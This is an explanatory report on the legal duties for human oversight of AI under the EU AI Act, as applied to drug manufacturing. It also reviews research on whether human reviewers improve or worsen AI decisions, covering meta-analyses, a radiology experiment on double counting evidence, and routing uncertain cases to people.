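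Clause 3.3 of the draft annex could make a firm measure how many errors its overseers catch, but neither article does. The duty on automation bias is also modest, because a person can know about the bias and still show it. A firm that wanted evidence of effective oversight would have to do more than these articles require.

### When the duties start to apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason lawmakers gave was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.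 By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

Systems on the market before those dates will mostly be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to a system's type and model, so later units of the same design are also exempt. A company could therefore buy such a unit in 2029 and not owe the duties in Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

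Since February 2025, the Act has required organisations that provide or use AI of any risk level it covers to address their staff's AI literacy. The July 2026 law weakened this duty. Firms must now take measures to support that literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Why most drug development falls outside the high-risk rules

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product-safety laws. Those laws cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, but not medicines. Or it can serve one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include employment, education, credit, policing and migration. The list does not include discovering drugs, planning trials or making medicines.

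Some common uses would probably fall as follows:

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets or designing molecules | No | Not a listed use |
| Drafting a clinical study report | No | Not a listed use |
| Checking vials for glass | No | EU medicines law is not among the listed product-safety laws |
| Stopping a factory robot when a worker comes close | Yes, but mainly under machinery law | It protects people from a machine |
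| Calculating a patient's dose | Often | The software may be a medical device |
| Screening job applicants | Usually | Employment is a listed use |

Many discovery systems have a second exemption, because the Act does not apply to AI that an organisation develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A general-purpose chatbot would not obviously qualify, because its developer did not build it only for research. But using it to design molecules would not be a high-risk use either way. Researchers must still follow ethical and professional standards and other EU law, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

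The European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. Lawmakers explained that a system does not have a safety function if its only purpose is something such as efficiency, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. They moved machinery to a separate set of rules, and the European Commission must add matching AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. The law lists Article 14 among the provisions these requirements must reflect, but not Article 26.

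The draft annex would have some factories monitor how consistently their inspectors work. If a factory used AI to evaluate the inspectors, that system could be high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's employment category includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. The camera that checks the medicine would still fall outside the high-risk rules.

In early discovery, none of these rules requires a person to approve a molecule. GMP does not apply at that stage, the FDA's draft guidance excludes discovery, and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover it. But regulators and ethics committees do review the evidence a company uses to justify giving a drug to people, whether or not AI produced it.

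### Who is legally responsible?

In the US, using AI does not relieve a manufacturer of its duties. The FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner and held the firm responsible for finding and correcting the causes of its violations. It also reminded the firm that manufacturers remain responsible for the quality of their drugs when they hire contractors. The same reasoning would apply to a company that bought an AI agent from a vendor, though the company might be able to sue the vendor.

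Executives can also be personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation. The case concerned food, but the same statute covers drugs. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. An executive who relied on an AI agent would struggle to show this if they could have hired a person who knew the rules.

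EU medicines law makes a "qualified person" personally responsible for certifying that each batch complies before the company can sell it. A model may supply some of the information, but it cannot certify the batch. The draft annex would also require manufacturers to review the documentation for a model's training and testing, even when a supplier did that work.

The AI Act divides responsibility between organisations. The provider may have breached Article 14 if the interface makes it impossible to stop a system, and the deployer may have breached Article 26 if staff lack the training or authority to stop it. These articles impose no separate duties on the employee who oversees the system. This offers the employee some protection from becoming a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, although an employer could still discipline them.

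The draft annex offers less protection, because it requires a firm that tests its model less to define the operator's responsibility in writing. Monitoring might show that the operator cannot do the job, and a fair employer would then change the job. But PIC/S proposes no minimum time per review and no limit on how many outputs one person may handle, so a firm could make an operator responsible for more decisions than anyone could properly check.

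## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

In experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever is better. Results vary widely between tasks. A company that adds human review to satisfy a regulator may therefore get better decisions than either could make alone, or worse decisions than its AI would have made without review.

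### How researchers compare unlike experiments

One research team might count correct diagnoses, while another times how long people take to write a report. To average such results, researchers convert each one to a common unit called Hedges' *g*:

*g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ typical spread of individual scores*

The spread is the standard deviation, and researchers apply a small correction for experiments with few participants. If staff working alone average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and staff with AI average 65, then *g* is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the staff with AI do better than the average person without it.

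The same five-point gain would give a *g* of 1 if the standard deviation were 5. A company therefore cannot convert an average *g* into errors caught or hours saved unless it knows how much its own staff's results vary.

### Two meta-analyses with the same pattern

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of many experiments. Most of those experiments used AI that did not generate text or images. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues followed it with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and adds new experiments as they appear. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

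| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results that include the AI alone | All 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |

The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the second is close to a fresh test of the first, although the same researchers used the same statistical model in both. The loss looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but chance could easily explain the difference. Combining the two 2026 averages doesn't show that AI alone beats people by 0.88, because the averages come from different sets of experiments.

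The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains in both analyses, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. This bias is unlikely to explain the loss, since researchers and journals presumably prefer to report that collaboration works. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments from the 2026 analysis, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

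The method of comparison also exaggerates the loss slightly. Each experiment compares the person and AI together with whichever of them scored higher alone. If the two are equally good, luck determines which scores higher, and the higher score tends to slightly overstate their ability. With 50 measurements behind each average, this would add at most about 0.08 to the apparent loss, too little to explain it.

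### Who is better alone?

The 2024 average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and AI when people were better on their own (*g* = +0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

The earlier example of hotel reviews and bird photographs shows the same split. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Adding people to the AI lowered accuracy by four points on the reviews, where people were less accurate than the AI, and raised it by 17 points on the birds, where they were more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

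Skilled people may gain less from a weaker AI than the 2024 results suggested. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. Where the person is stronger, a combination that outperforms the person also outperforms the AI, so this comparison shows whether the combination beats both.

### Creating, deciding and dividing the work

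In the 2024 results, the kind of task also seemed to matter. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and slightly better when they created open-ended work such as text or images (+0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be zero (−0.09 to 0.48).

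Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something usually involves coming up with an idea, which a person may do better, and filling in routine detail, which AI may do as well or better. By that reasoning, a drug company might gain more when staff use AI to draft a clinical study report than when they use it to decide whether to accept or reject vials. The 2026 analysis offers another explanation. AI alone beat people by a wide margin on decisions but was about equal to them at creating things, so its advantage may explain the losses on decision tasks.

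In most of the 2024 experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer and the person then chose. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the job in advance, too few to show whether this helped. In 2026, some division of labour was associated with better results relative to people alone (p = 0.005) and relative to the better of the person and the AI (p = 0.031).

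This does not prove that dividing the work causes better results, because nobody randomly assigned the experiments to either approach. Researchers who divide a task probably choose one that is easy to divide and already know which part the AI does well. They may also recruit different kinds of participants, which could matter because paid online participants gained less from AI than others did.

Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, which makes false positives more likely. A standard correction for even two tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the result for synergy would no longer be significant. Such findings can also change between analyses. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026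 one. To settle the question, researchers would have to give similar people the same task and the same AI, and randomly assign them to divide the work or to review complete answers.

### A study that reports synergy

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone, then others while chatting with one of two language models. Riedl and Weidmann report gains of 24 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta.

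Both figures are gains over people alone, so they measure augmentation. Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" more broadly, for any improvement from the joint process, including a person's skill in questioning the AI and deciding whether to believe it. They report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which scored 71%. That would be synergy in the stricter sense, but the comparison depends on how GPT-4o was tested.

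The data come from Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, who tested each model alone in two ways. In one, the model had to answer with a single letter, which left it no room to work through the problem. In the other, it could write freely, as it did when it chatted with participants. The 71% comes from the single-letter test. Averaging the subject scores over all 396 questions gives a fuller comparison:

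| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, writing freely | 87% | 64% |
| People with AI | 78% | 69% to 73% |

These are raw averages, whereas Riedl and Weidmann's gains come from a model that adjusts for question difficulty and participant ability.

Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when it could write freely, scored nine points higher than people using GPT-4o. The gap was statistically significant in every subject except moral reasoning. Participants could have scored about 87% by giving the model each question in full and accepting its answer. However, Chang and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to type their questions. The gap might be smaller in ordinary use.

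People with Llama did better overall than either people or Llama alone, even when Llama could write freely. The scores by subject suggest that this synergy arose because people were better at moral reasoning, while Llama alone did at least as well as people alone in the other subjects. On moral reasoning, people alone scored 79%, Llama alone 49%, and the two together 72% to 74%. In the other subjects, adding a person to Llama made no statistically significant difference. If people had answered the moral questions alone and Llama had answered the rest, they would have scored about 70% overall, which would have matched their score in the conversations.

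Riedl and Weidmann also found that people improved on questions that the AI "could not solve alone", which would mean that people did more than copy its answers. But the researchers identified those questions from the single-letter test, so the model could probably have solved some of them by writing out its reasoning.

Another of their analyses avoids this problem by using the free-writing scores. On questions that the person and the AI would both probably get wrong alone, people with AI beat the more accurate of the two by 4.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). This is better evidence that conversation can produce answers neither would have reached alone. But the result applies only to hard questions, and few of these questions were hard for GPT-4o.

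Riedl and Weidmann contrast these conversations with an older experiment in which people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. The older experiment is the clearer case of synergy by the stricter definition. On beer reviews, for example, people alone judged 82% correctly, the AI alone 84%, and people with the AI 89%. People with the AI also did better than either alone on book reviews and on questions from a law-school entrance test, although the law-school result might not hold for other questions of the same kind.

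Riedl and Weidmann still contrast the older experiment with synergy, because its gains came from people following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people working alone. A firm could be pleased with the overall accuracy and still worry about these errors, especially if they include the most harmful ones.

Their analysis also suggests that doing a task well alone and doing it well with AI are partly separate abilities. The correlation between the two was 0.34 in the main analysis, and 0.64 among people whose solo ability they could measure more precisely. A company's best chemist may therefore not be its best reviewer of an AI's proposals.

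### Do short experiments say much about real work?

Chang and colleagues' experiment took about 25 minutes. A chemist who uses the same model for a year has much more time to learn where it fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* raises this objection about learning against the 2024 meta-analysis. It reanalyzed all 74 papers and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn, for example by not telling them whether their answers had been right. There was tentative evidence that synergy was higher when people did get this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when people also got feedback, and with performance losses when they did not.

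The experiments being compared again differ in other ways, but the idea is plausible and matters for drug development. Chemists who choose molecules may learn within days whether the AI was right, while people who choose a disease target may wait years, and by then the company may have replaced the AI. If people need feedback, the experiments may underestimate how well people and AI do together at choosing molecules but be about right for choosing targets.

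Findings in medicine are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the two together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. It also cites a randomised experiment on work similar to a drug company's own, in which staff checked whether cancer patients might qualify for trials. Staff using AI were much faster than people who reviewed the charts by hand, and equally accurate. A company would probably count that as a success, even without a gain in accuracy.

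### How much can one average hide?

In both meta-analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. So despite an average loss of 0.35, people and AI together could still have outperformed either alone in many experiments. The averages also combine speed, accuracy and quality, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. None of the averages covers long-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills.

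Only about one in eleven of the 2026 results includes a test of the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make the average loss larger than in a typical workplace. They may also leave the test out when AI obviously could not do the job without people.

### Can automated extraction be trusted?

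AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. They sorted through 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and copied out the numbers. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI tools sometimes omit results or invent values when they extract data, and that these errors can enter the averages unnoticed. People make many such errors too. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Bobrovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.1% accuracy for the researchers' own AI system and 79.7% for people.

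Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI model, from a different company, check another 30. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all papers could contain errors, and the second model could have missed some.

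The best reason to trust the overall pattern is that the 2024 analysis also found it, using data that people extracted by hand. Random mistakes by the agents would make the averages less precise but would be unlikely to reproduce that pattern. The more detailed results, such as the one on division of labour, are more vulnerable to such mistakes because they rest on fewer experiments.

### Would better AI change the result?

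GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are far behind current models, and peer-reviewed experiments always lag behind the latest AI. With better AI, people and AI together will probably outperform people alone by more. They may also fall further short of AI alone, because people will find it harder to improve on the AI's work.

In Chang and colleagues' data, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People with the weaker Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when both worked alone, but by only five to nine points when people used them. A company that bought the better model without changing how people worked with it would have lost most of the improvement.

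Newer models might also work better with people, for instance by prompting users for information they left out. That could reduce the loss even as the AI's own scores rise. Because *AutoAnalysis* updates itself, it should eventually show which effect is larger.

### What the averages mean for a drug company

A drug company that introduces AI should first find out whether the AI or its staff do the task better alone. If the AI does, the averages suggest that reviewers may be lowering its accuracy. If the staff do, AI advice is less likely to worsen performance, but the 2026 results don't guarantee a large improvement.

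The averages are not enough reason for a company to remove its reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth keeping even where AI is cheaper and more accurate overall, if they prevent rare but very damaging errors, such as releasing a contaminated batch.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says many organisations overestimate how well their current systems work. The article recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Thomas Malone, a co-author, says it would be wrong to conclude from the averages that companies should give up on collaboration.

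Such a test can be fairly small if the company scores the AI's answers before and after review. Suppose that in every 100 answers, reviewers correct three wrong ones but spoil seven right ones, the same net loss of four points as in the hotel reviews. The company would need about 490 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. It would need more if only a few reviewers took part, because each person tends to repeat the same mistakes. For choosing molecules, laboratory tests can supply the answers. For choosing targets, few companies will ever have 490 known outcomes, so most will have to rely more on judgment about how to involve people.

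## Why can a human reviewer make a good system worse, and what prevents it?

A reviewer who overrules an AI can fix its mistakes, but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. A very accurate AI leaves few mistakes to fix, so even a careful reviewer can make the system worse overall. Skilled people replace right answers partly because they treat the AI's opinion as new evidence when it is based on the same scan or data they have already seen. The best-tested remedy is to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is reliable and have people decide the rest.

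### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *o* of its right ones. The correct answers after review are the right ones that the reviewer left alone plus the wrong ones that the reviewer fixed:

*accuracy after review = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c*

Review helps only if this is greater than *a*, which means that (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *ao*. Rearranged, the condition is:

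*c / o > a / (1 − a)*

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for every wrong one. For an AI that is 90% accurate, that number is nine, so a reviewer raises accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 6% of the right answers has a ratio of only 6.7. In 1,000 cases, this reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 54 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.6%.

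With a weaker AI, the same reviewer would be a real help:

| AI alone | *c/o* must exceed | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 77.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.6% |
| 98% | 49 | 92.9% |

When the AI is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who still corrects 40% of its errors must spoil fewer than about one right answer in 120 to improve on the AI alone. But *c* and *o* would probably change with the AI. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers who come to trust it may overrule it less, which would spoil fewer right answers but also correct fewer errors. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to measure both shares again.

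The AI's accuracy sets the bar, but a company can't tell from that accuracy whether its staff will clear it. In the experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs, the AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, so the bar was 2.7 for both. People cleared it on the photographs but not on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, which suggests that missing the bar is common.

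### When a missed defect costs more than a false alarm

The rule above counts all mistakes equally, but in a medicines factory a missed defect can injure a patient, while a false alarm wastes a vial. Suppose the 40 errors the reviewer corrects are 20 defects the AI missed and 20 false alarms. Suppose also that the reviewer spoils 54 correct answers by holding back 50 good vials and releasing 4 defective ones. The net result is 16 fewer missed defects and 30 more false alarms. Accuracy still falls, but the review is worthwhile if a missed defect does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a contaminated injection, the ratio is surely far higher.

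High stakes don't always justify adding a reviewer, though, because one who releases more defects than they catch does more harm as missed defects become more serious. A factory could prevent this by letting inspectors hold back vials that the AI passed but not release vials that it rejected. In the example, inspectors would still catch 20 defects that the AI missed and would no longer release any that it caught, but they could not rescue the 20 good vials that it had rejected. The restriction would be worthwhile if a missed defect were more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

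The factory might also get the same protection by lowering the AI's cut-off for rejecting a vial. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the factory minimises its expected cost by rejecting any vial whose probability of a defect exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The cut-off is 50% when the costs are equal and 1% when a miss costs 99 times as much. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, a reviewer who makes the system safer by rejecting more vials may only be doing what a lower cut-off could do without a reviewer. A fair test would therefore compare the reviewer with an AI whose cut-off already reflects the real costs.

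### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it rests on the same information as the reviewer's own. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist reads the scan and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%, and an AI reads the same scan and gives the same odds. If the two opinions were independent, the radiologist could multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both rest on the same shadow in the image, the second opinion adds no evidence and the odds are still 4 to 1.

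In that case the radiologist is overconfident but would probably make the same decision. The mistake does more damage when the radiologist has a good reason to disagree with the AI. Suppose the shadow suggests disease at 4 to 1, but the patient's history cuts the odds to a twelfth of that. The radiologist correctly arrives at 1 to 3, or 25%. Then the AI, which has only the scan, reports 4 to 1. A radiologist who counts this as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, gets 4 to 3, or 57%, and changes a sound "probably not" to "probably yes".

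A second opinion adds much more information when it is independent of the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, because the disease is so rare that most flags are false alarms. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. If the same smudge on the image caused both flags, the probability would still be 6.5%. How much their agreement tells us therefore depends on what each opinion was based on, and an AI's probability alone does not show that.

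### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for this mistake among professionals in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. This appears to be the study that Autor and Manyika discussed in The Atlantic. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone or with the AI's probabilities for different conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

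The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not significantly improve their average performance. They did use the predictions, which moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. There is still good reason to keep radiologists involved, because the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the expert standard.

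The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They did harm when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the patient was healthy. People who combine evidence correctly should do at least as well on average when they have more of it, so these radiologists must have combined it badly.

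To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had judged both with and without the AI. They worked with log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, which turn the multiplication in the examples above into addition:

*final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)*

A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their own reading had not already covered. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists treated all the AI's evidence as new and gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own reading.

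The radiologists were therefore double-counting the AI's evidence and also underweighting it. Underweighting alone could not explain the harm, because even too small a move in the right direction helps, but double counting can move a person in the wrong direction. In 22.5% of assessments, double counting would have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction from correct reasoning, and these were among the assessments that got worse with the AI.

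The radiologists did not get the full benefit of combining their judgment with the AI's. A statistical formula that combined their unaided readings with the AI's predictions scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but a company could not easily have picked them out in advance, because neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

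The scoring standard is imperfect because the five experts behind it could share a mistake, though the main results held under several other standards. The AI was an image classifier from 2019. A current system that explained its findings and considered the patient's history might lead to different errors, and radiologists who used one for years might learn when to discount its findings.

### How much overlap is too much?

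Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of double counting. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence, some of which they share. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is high when the resulting estimates vary little around the truth. Precision is *τ₀* for what everyone knew beforehand, *τ_H* for the person's evidence and *τ_A* for the AI's. If the person wrongly treats the AI's estimate as independent, their average squared error is:

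*error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A*

The first term is the error they would make if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The error is 1/(*τ₀* + *τ_H*) for the person alone and 1/(*τ₀* + *τ_A*) for the AI alone.

If prior knowledge is as precise as the person's own evidence, the best arrangement depends on the overlap and on how precise the AI's evidence is relative to the person's:

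| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 times as precise | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Up to 0.68 times as precise | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Until the AI matches the person | Never | Once the AI is more precise |

Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is below half, but it does harm when the overlap is above half, because the person gains little new evidence and counts a lot of old evidence twice. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would always gain from the AI and do at least as well as the AI alone.

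Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly the same as an AI improves, as long as it uses the same kinds of sources. If people keep double-counting, a good enough AI will then always do better without them. By this reasoning, if a drug company's model learns from the same laboratory results that its chemists read, combining the model's judgment with theirs should eventually stop helping, unless the chemists learn to allow for the overlap.

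In the model, people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are, and double counting is their only mistake. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, so the exact thresholds would not apply to them. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to later research, so a company cannot yet tell which row of the table applies to it.

### Can a fixed rule combine the two opinions?

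If people combine their own opinions with an AI's badly, a company might want a formula to do it, such as averaging the person's and the AI's probabilities or following whichever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no either essentially always follows the same party or in some situations does worse than the less accurate of the two. The theorem assumes that the person and the AI are both calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the cases each rates as 70% likely turn out to be true.

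The following invented case shows how this can happen. A chemist and a model each estimate the chance that a compound will work, for 70 compounds:

| Compounds | Chemist's estimate | Model's estimate | Number that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 50 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 4 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 4 |

The reviewer and the system are both calibrated. Each gives 90% to 60 compounds, of which 54 work, and 40% to ten compounds, of which four work. Alone, each would judge 60 of the 70 compounds correctly. Following whichever is more confident means accepting all 70, which is right for only 58. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result. A 90% estimate is reliable overall, but much less so when the other party disagrees.

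The theorem does allow one party to overrule the other when it is certain, as long as it is never wrong in those cases. A company could therefore let the AI decide and have a chemist step in only for obvious errors, such as a structure that cannot exist. The guarantee no longer holds if the chemist also overrules the AI when only 95% sure.

Peng and colleagues also do not rule out gains when the two parties' predictions are independent, or when someone has learned from past cases how they relate. In the example, a team that had kept records would notice that only 40% of the compounds work when the chemist and the model disagree. It could then reject every disputed compound and judge 62 of the 70 correctly, more than either would alone. The theorem is also about the worst case, so averaging may work well in a particular laboratory, but the company can't know that without checking the results.

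### Dividing the work

When a person and an AI do separate parts of a job, the person cannot make the AI's answers worse. Suppose choosing a molecule well requires two correct judgments, one about its potency and one about whether the laboratory can synthesize it. The AI is right 90% of the time on potency and 70% on synthesis, while a chemist is right 75% of the time on potency and 90% on synthesis. If these errors are independent, the AI alone gets both judgments right 63% of the time and the chemist alone 68%. If the AI judges potency and the chemist judges synthesis, they get both right 81% of the time.

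*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) recommends something similar, setting the AI's role by the type of task and by whether the person or the AI is better at it. The idea is sensible, but the meta-analyses showed that researchers have rarely tested it. A company also needs to know whether the person or the AI is better at each part of a decision, and some decisions are hard to split into parts.

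Dividing the evidence may be easier. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, points out that a slightly weaker AI can help a team more if it uses information the person doesn't have. Amin and colleagues similarly suggest training AI to predict what people miss. A company that chooses between two models on accuracy alone could therefore buy the one that helps its staff less.

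### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some organisations may prefer to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This stops the AI from steering what they look at, and it helped in the experiments that Green cited. But reviewers must still combine the two answers afterwards, and they may count the shared evidence twice.

In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists each read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI, then read them again with its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. Some of their evidence of double counting also comes from this group, so making an unaided judgment first does not seem to prevent it reliably. But the researchers did not design this part to compare the two orders directly, and the reading with the AI was also a second look at the same patient. A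 proper test would randomly assign reviewers to answer before or after they see the AI's output.

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer has a more certain benefit: it leaves a record. A company can compare the reviewer's unaided answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer, once known, to work out how often reviewers correct or spoil the AI's answers and which errors both make. It can also learn what disagreements mean, as in the example of the 70 compounds. Because a person must read every case in full, which took the radiologists an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, a company might do this only for a random sample.

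### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Another remedy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and have people decide the rest. The "undecided" answer in the EU's draft annex would allow a medicines factory to do this. Suppose an AI is confident in 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 98% of those right, but gets only 60% of the other 200 right. Alone, it gets 784 + 120 = 904 right, or 90.4%. If people decide the 200 uncertain cases and get 80% right, the total rises to 784 + 160 = 944, or 94.4%.

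The break-even rule explains why this works. To break even, a reviewer would have to be 49 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer in the confident cases, but only 1.5 times as likely in the uncertain ones. Even the reviewer who made the 90%-accurate system worse would raise accuracy on the uncertain cases from 60% to about 72%.

Routing uncertain cases to people fails if they are no better than the AI at those cases. A blurred image may be hard for everyone. If people got only 55% of the uncertain cases right, overall accuracy would fall to 89.4%, slightly worse than the AI alone. The company should measure how well people do at each level of the AI's confidence and send them only the cases where they do better.

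It also fails if the AI's confidence is misleading. If the AI were right in only 88% of its confident cases, the total would be 86.4% even with good human decisions on the rest, and nobody would review the 96 confident mistakes. Language models are a particular worry. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research by Xiong and colleagues in which models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. A company can correct for this by checking how often the model was right at each stated confidence level in past cases, but the correction may not hold for new kinds of cases, such as the packaging site's deviations, which the quality team's AI underrated.

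Even when the system's confidence is accurate, 16 of the 800 confident answers are wrong. If those include the contaminated batches, high average accuracy isn't enough, and the company would need another way to catch these errors, such as random audits or a stricter cut-off for dangerous errors. People who see only hard cases must also stay attentive and keep their skills.

### An experiment on routing

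*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested routing on fact-checking. Members of the US public judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true and earned a cash bonus for each correct answer. They could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could not. The researchers had first replaced the AI's raw scores with the actual share of true statements at each score, so its stated confidence was accurate.

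In the first stage, about 1,500 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate in front of them. They did better than the AI when it put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. In the second stage, 2,000 people worked under several arrangements:

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate shown | 72.3% |
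| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases; people on the rest, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases; people on the rest, with its estimate | 74.9% |

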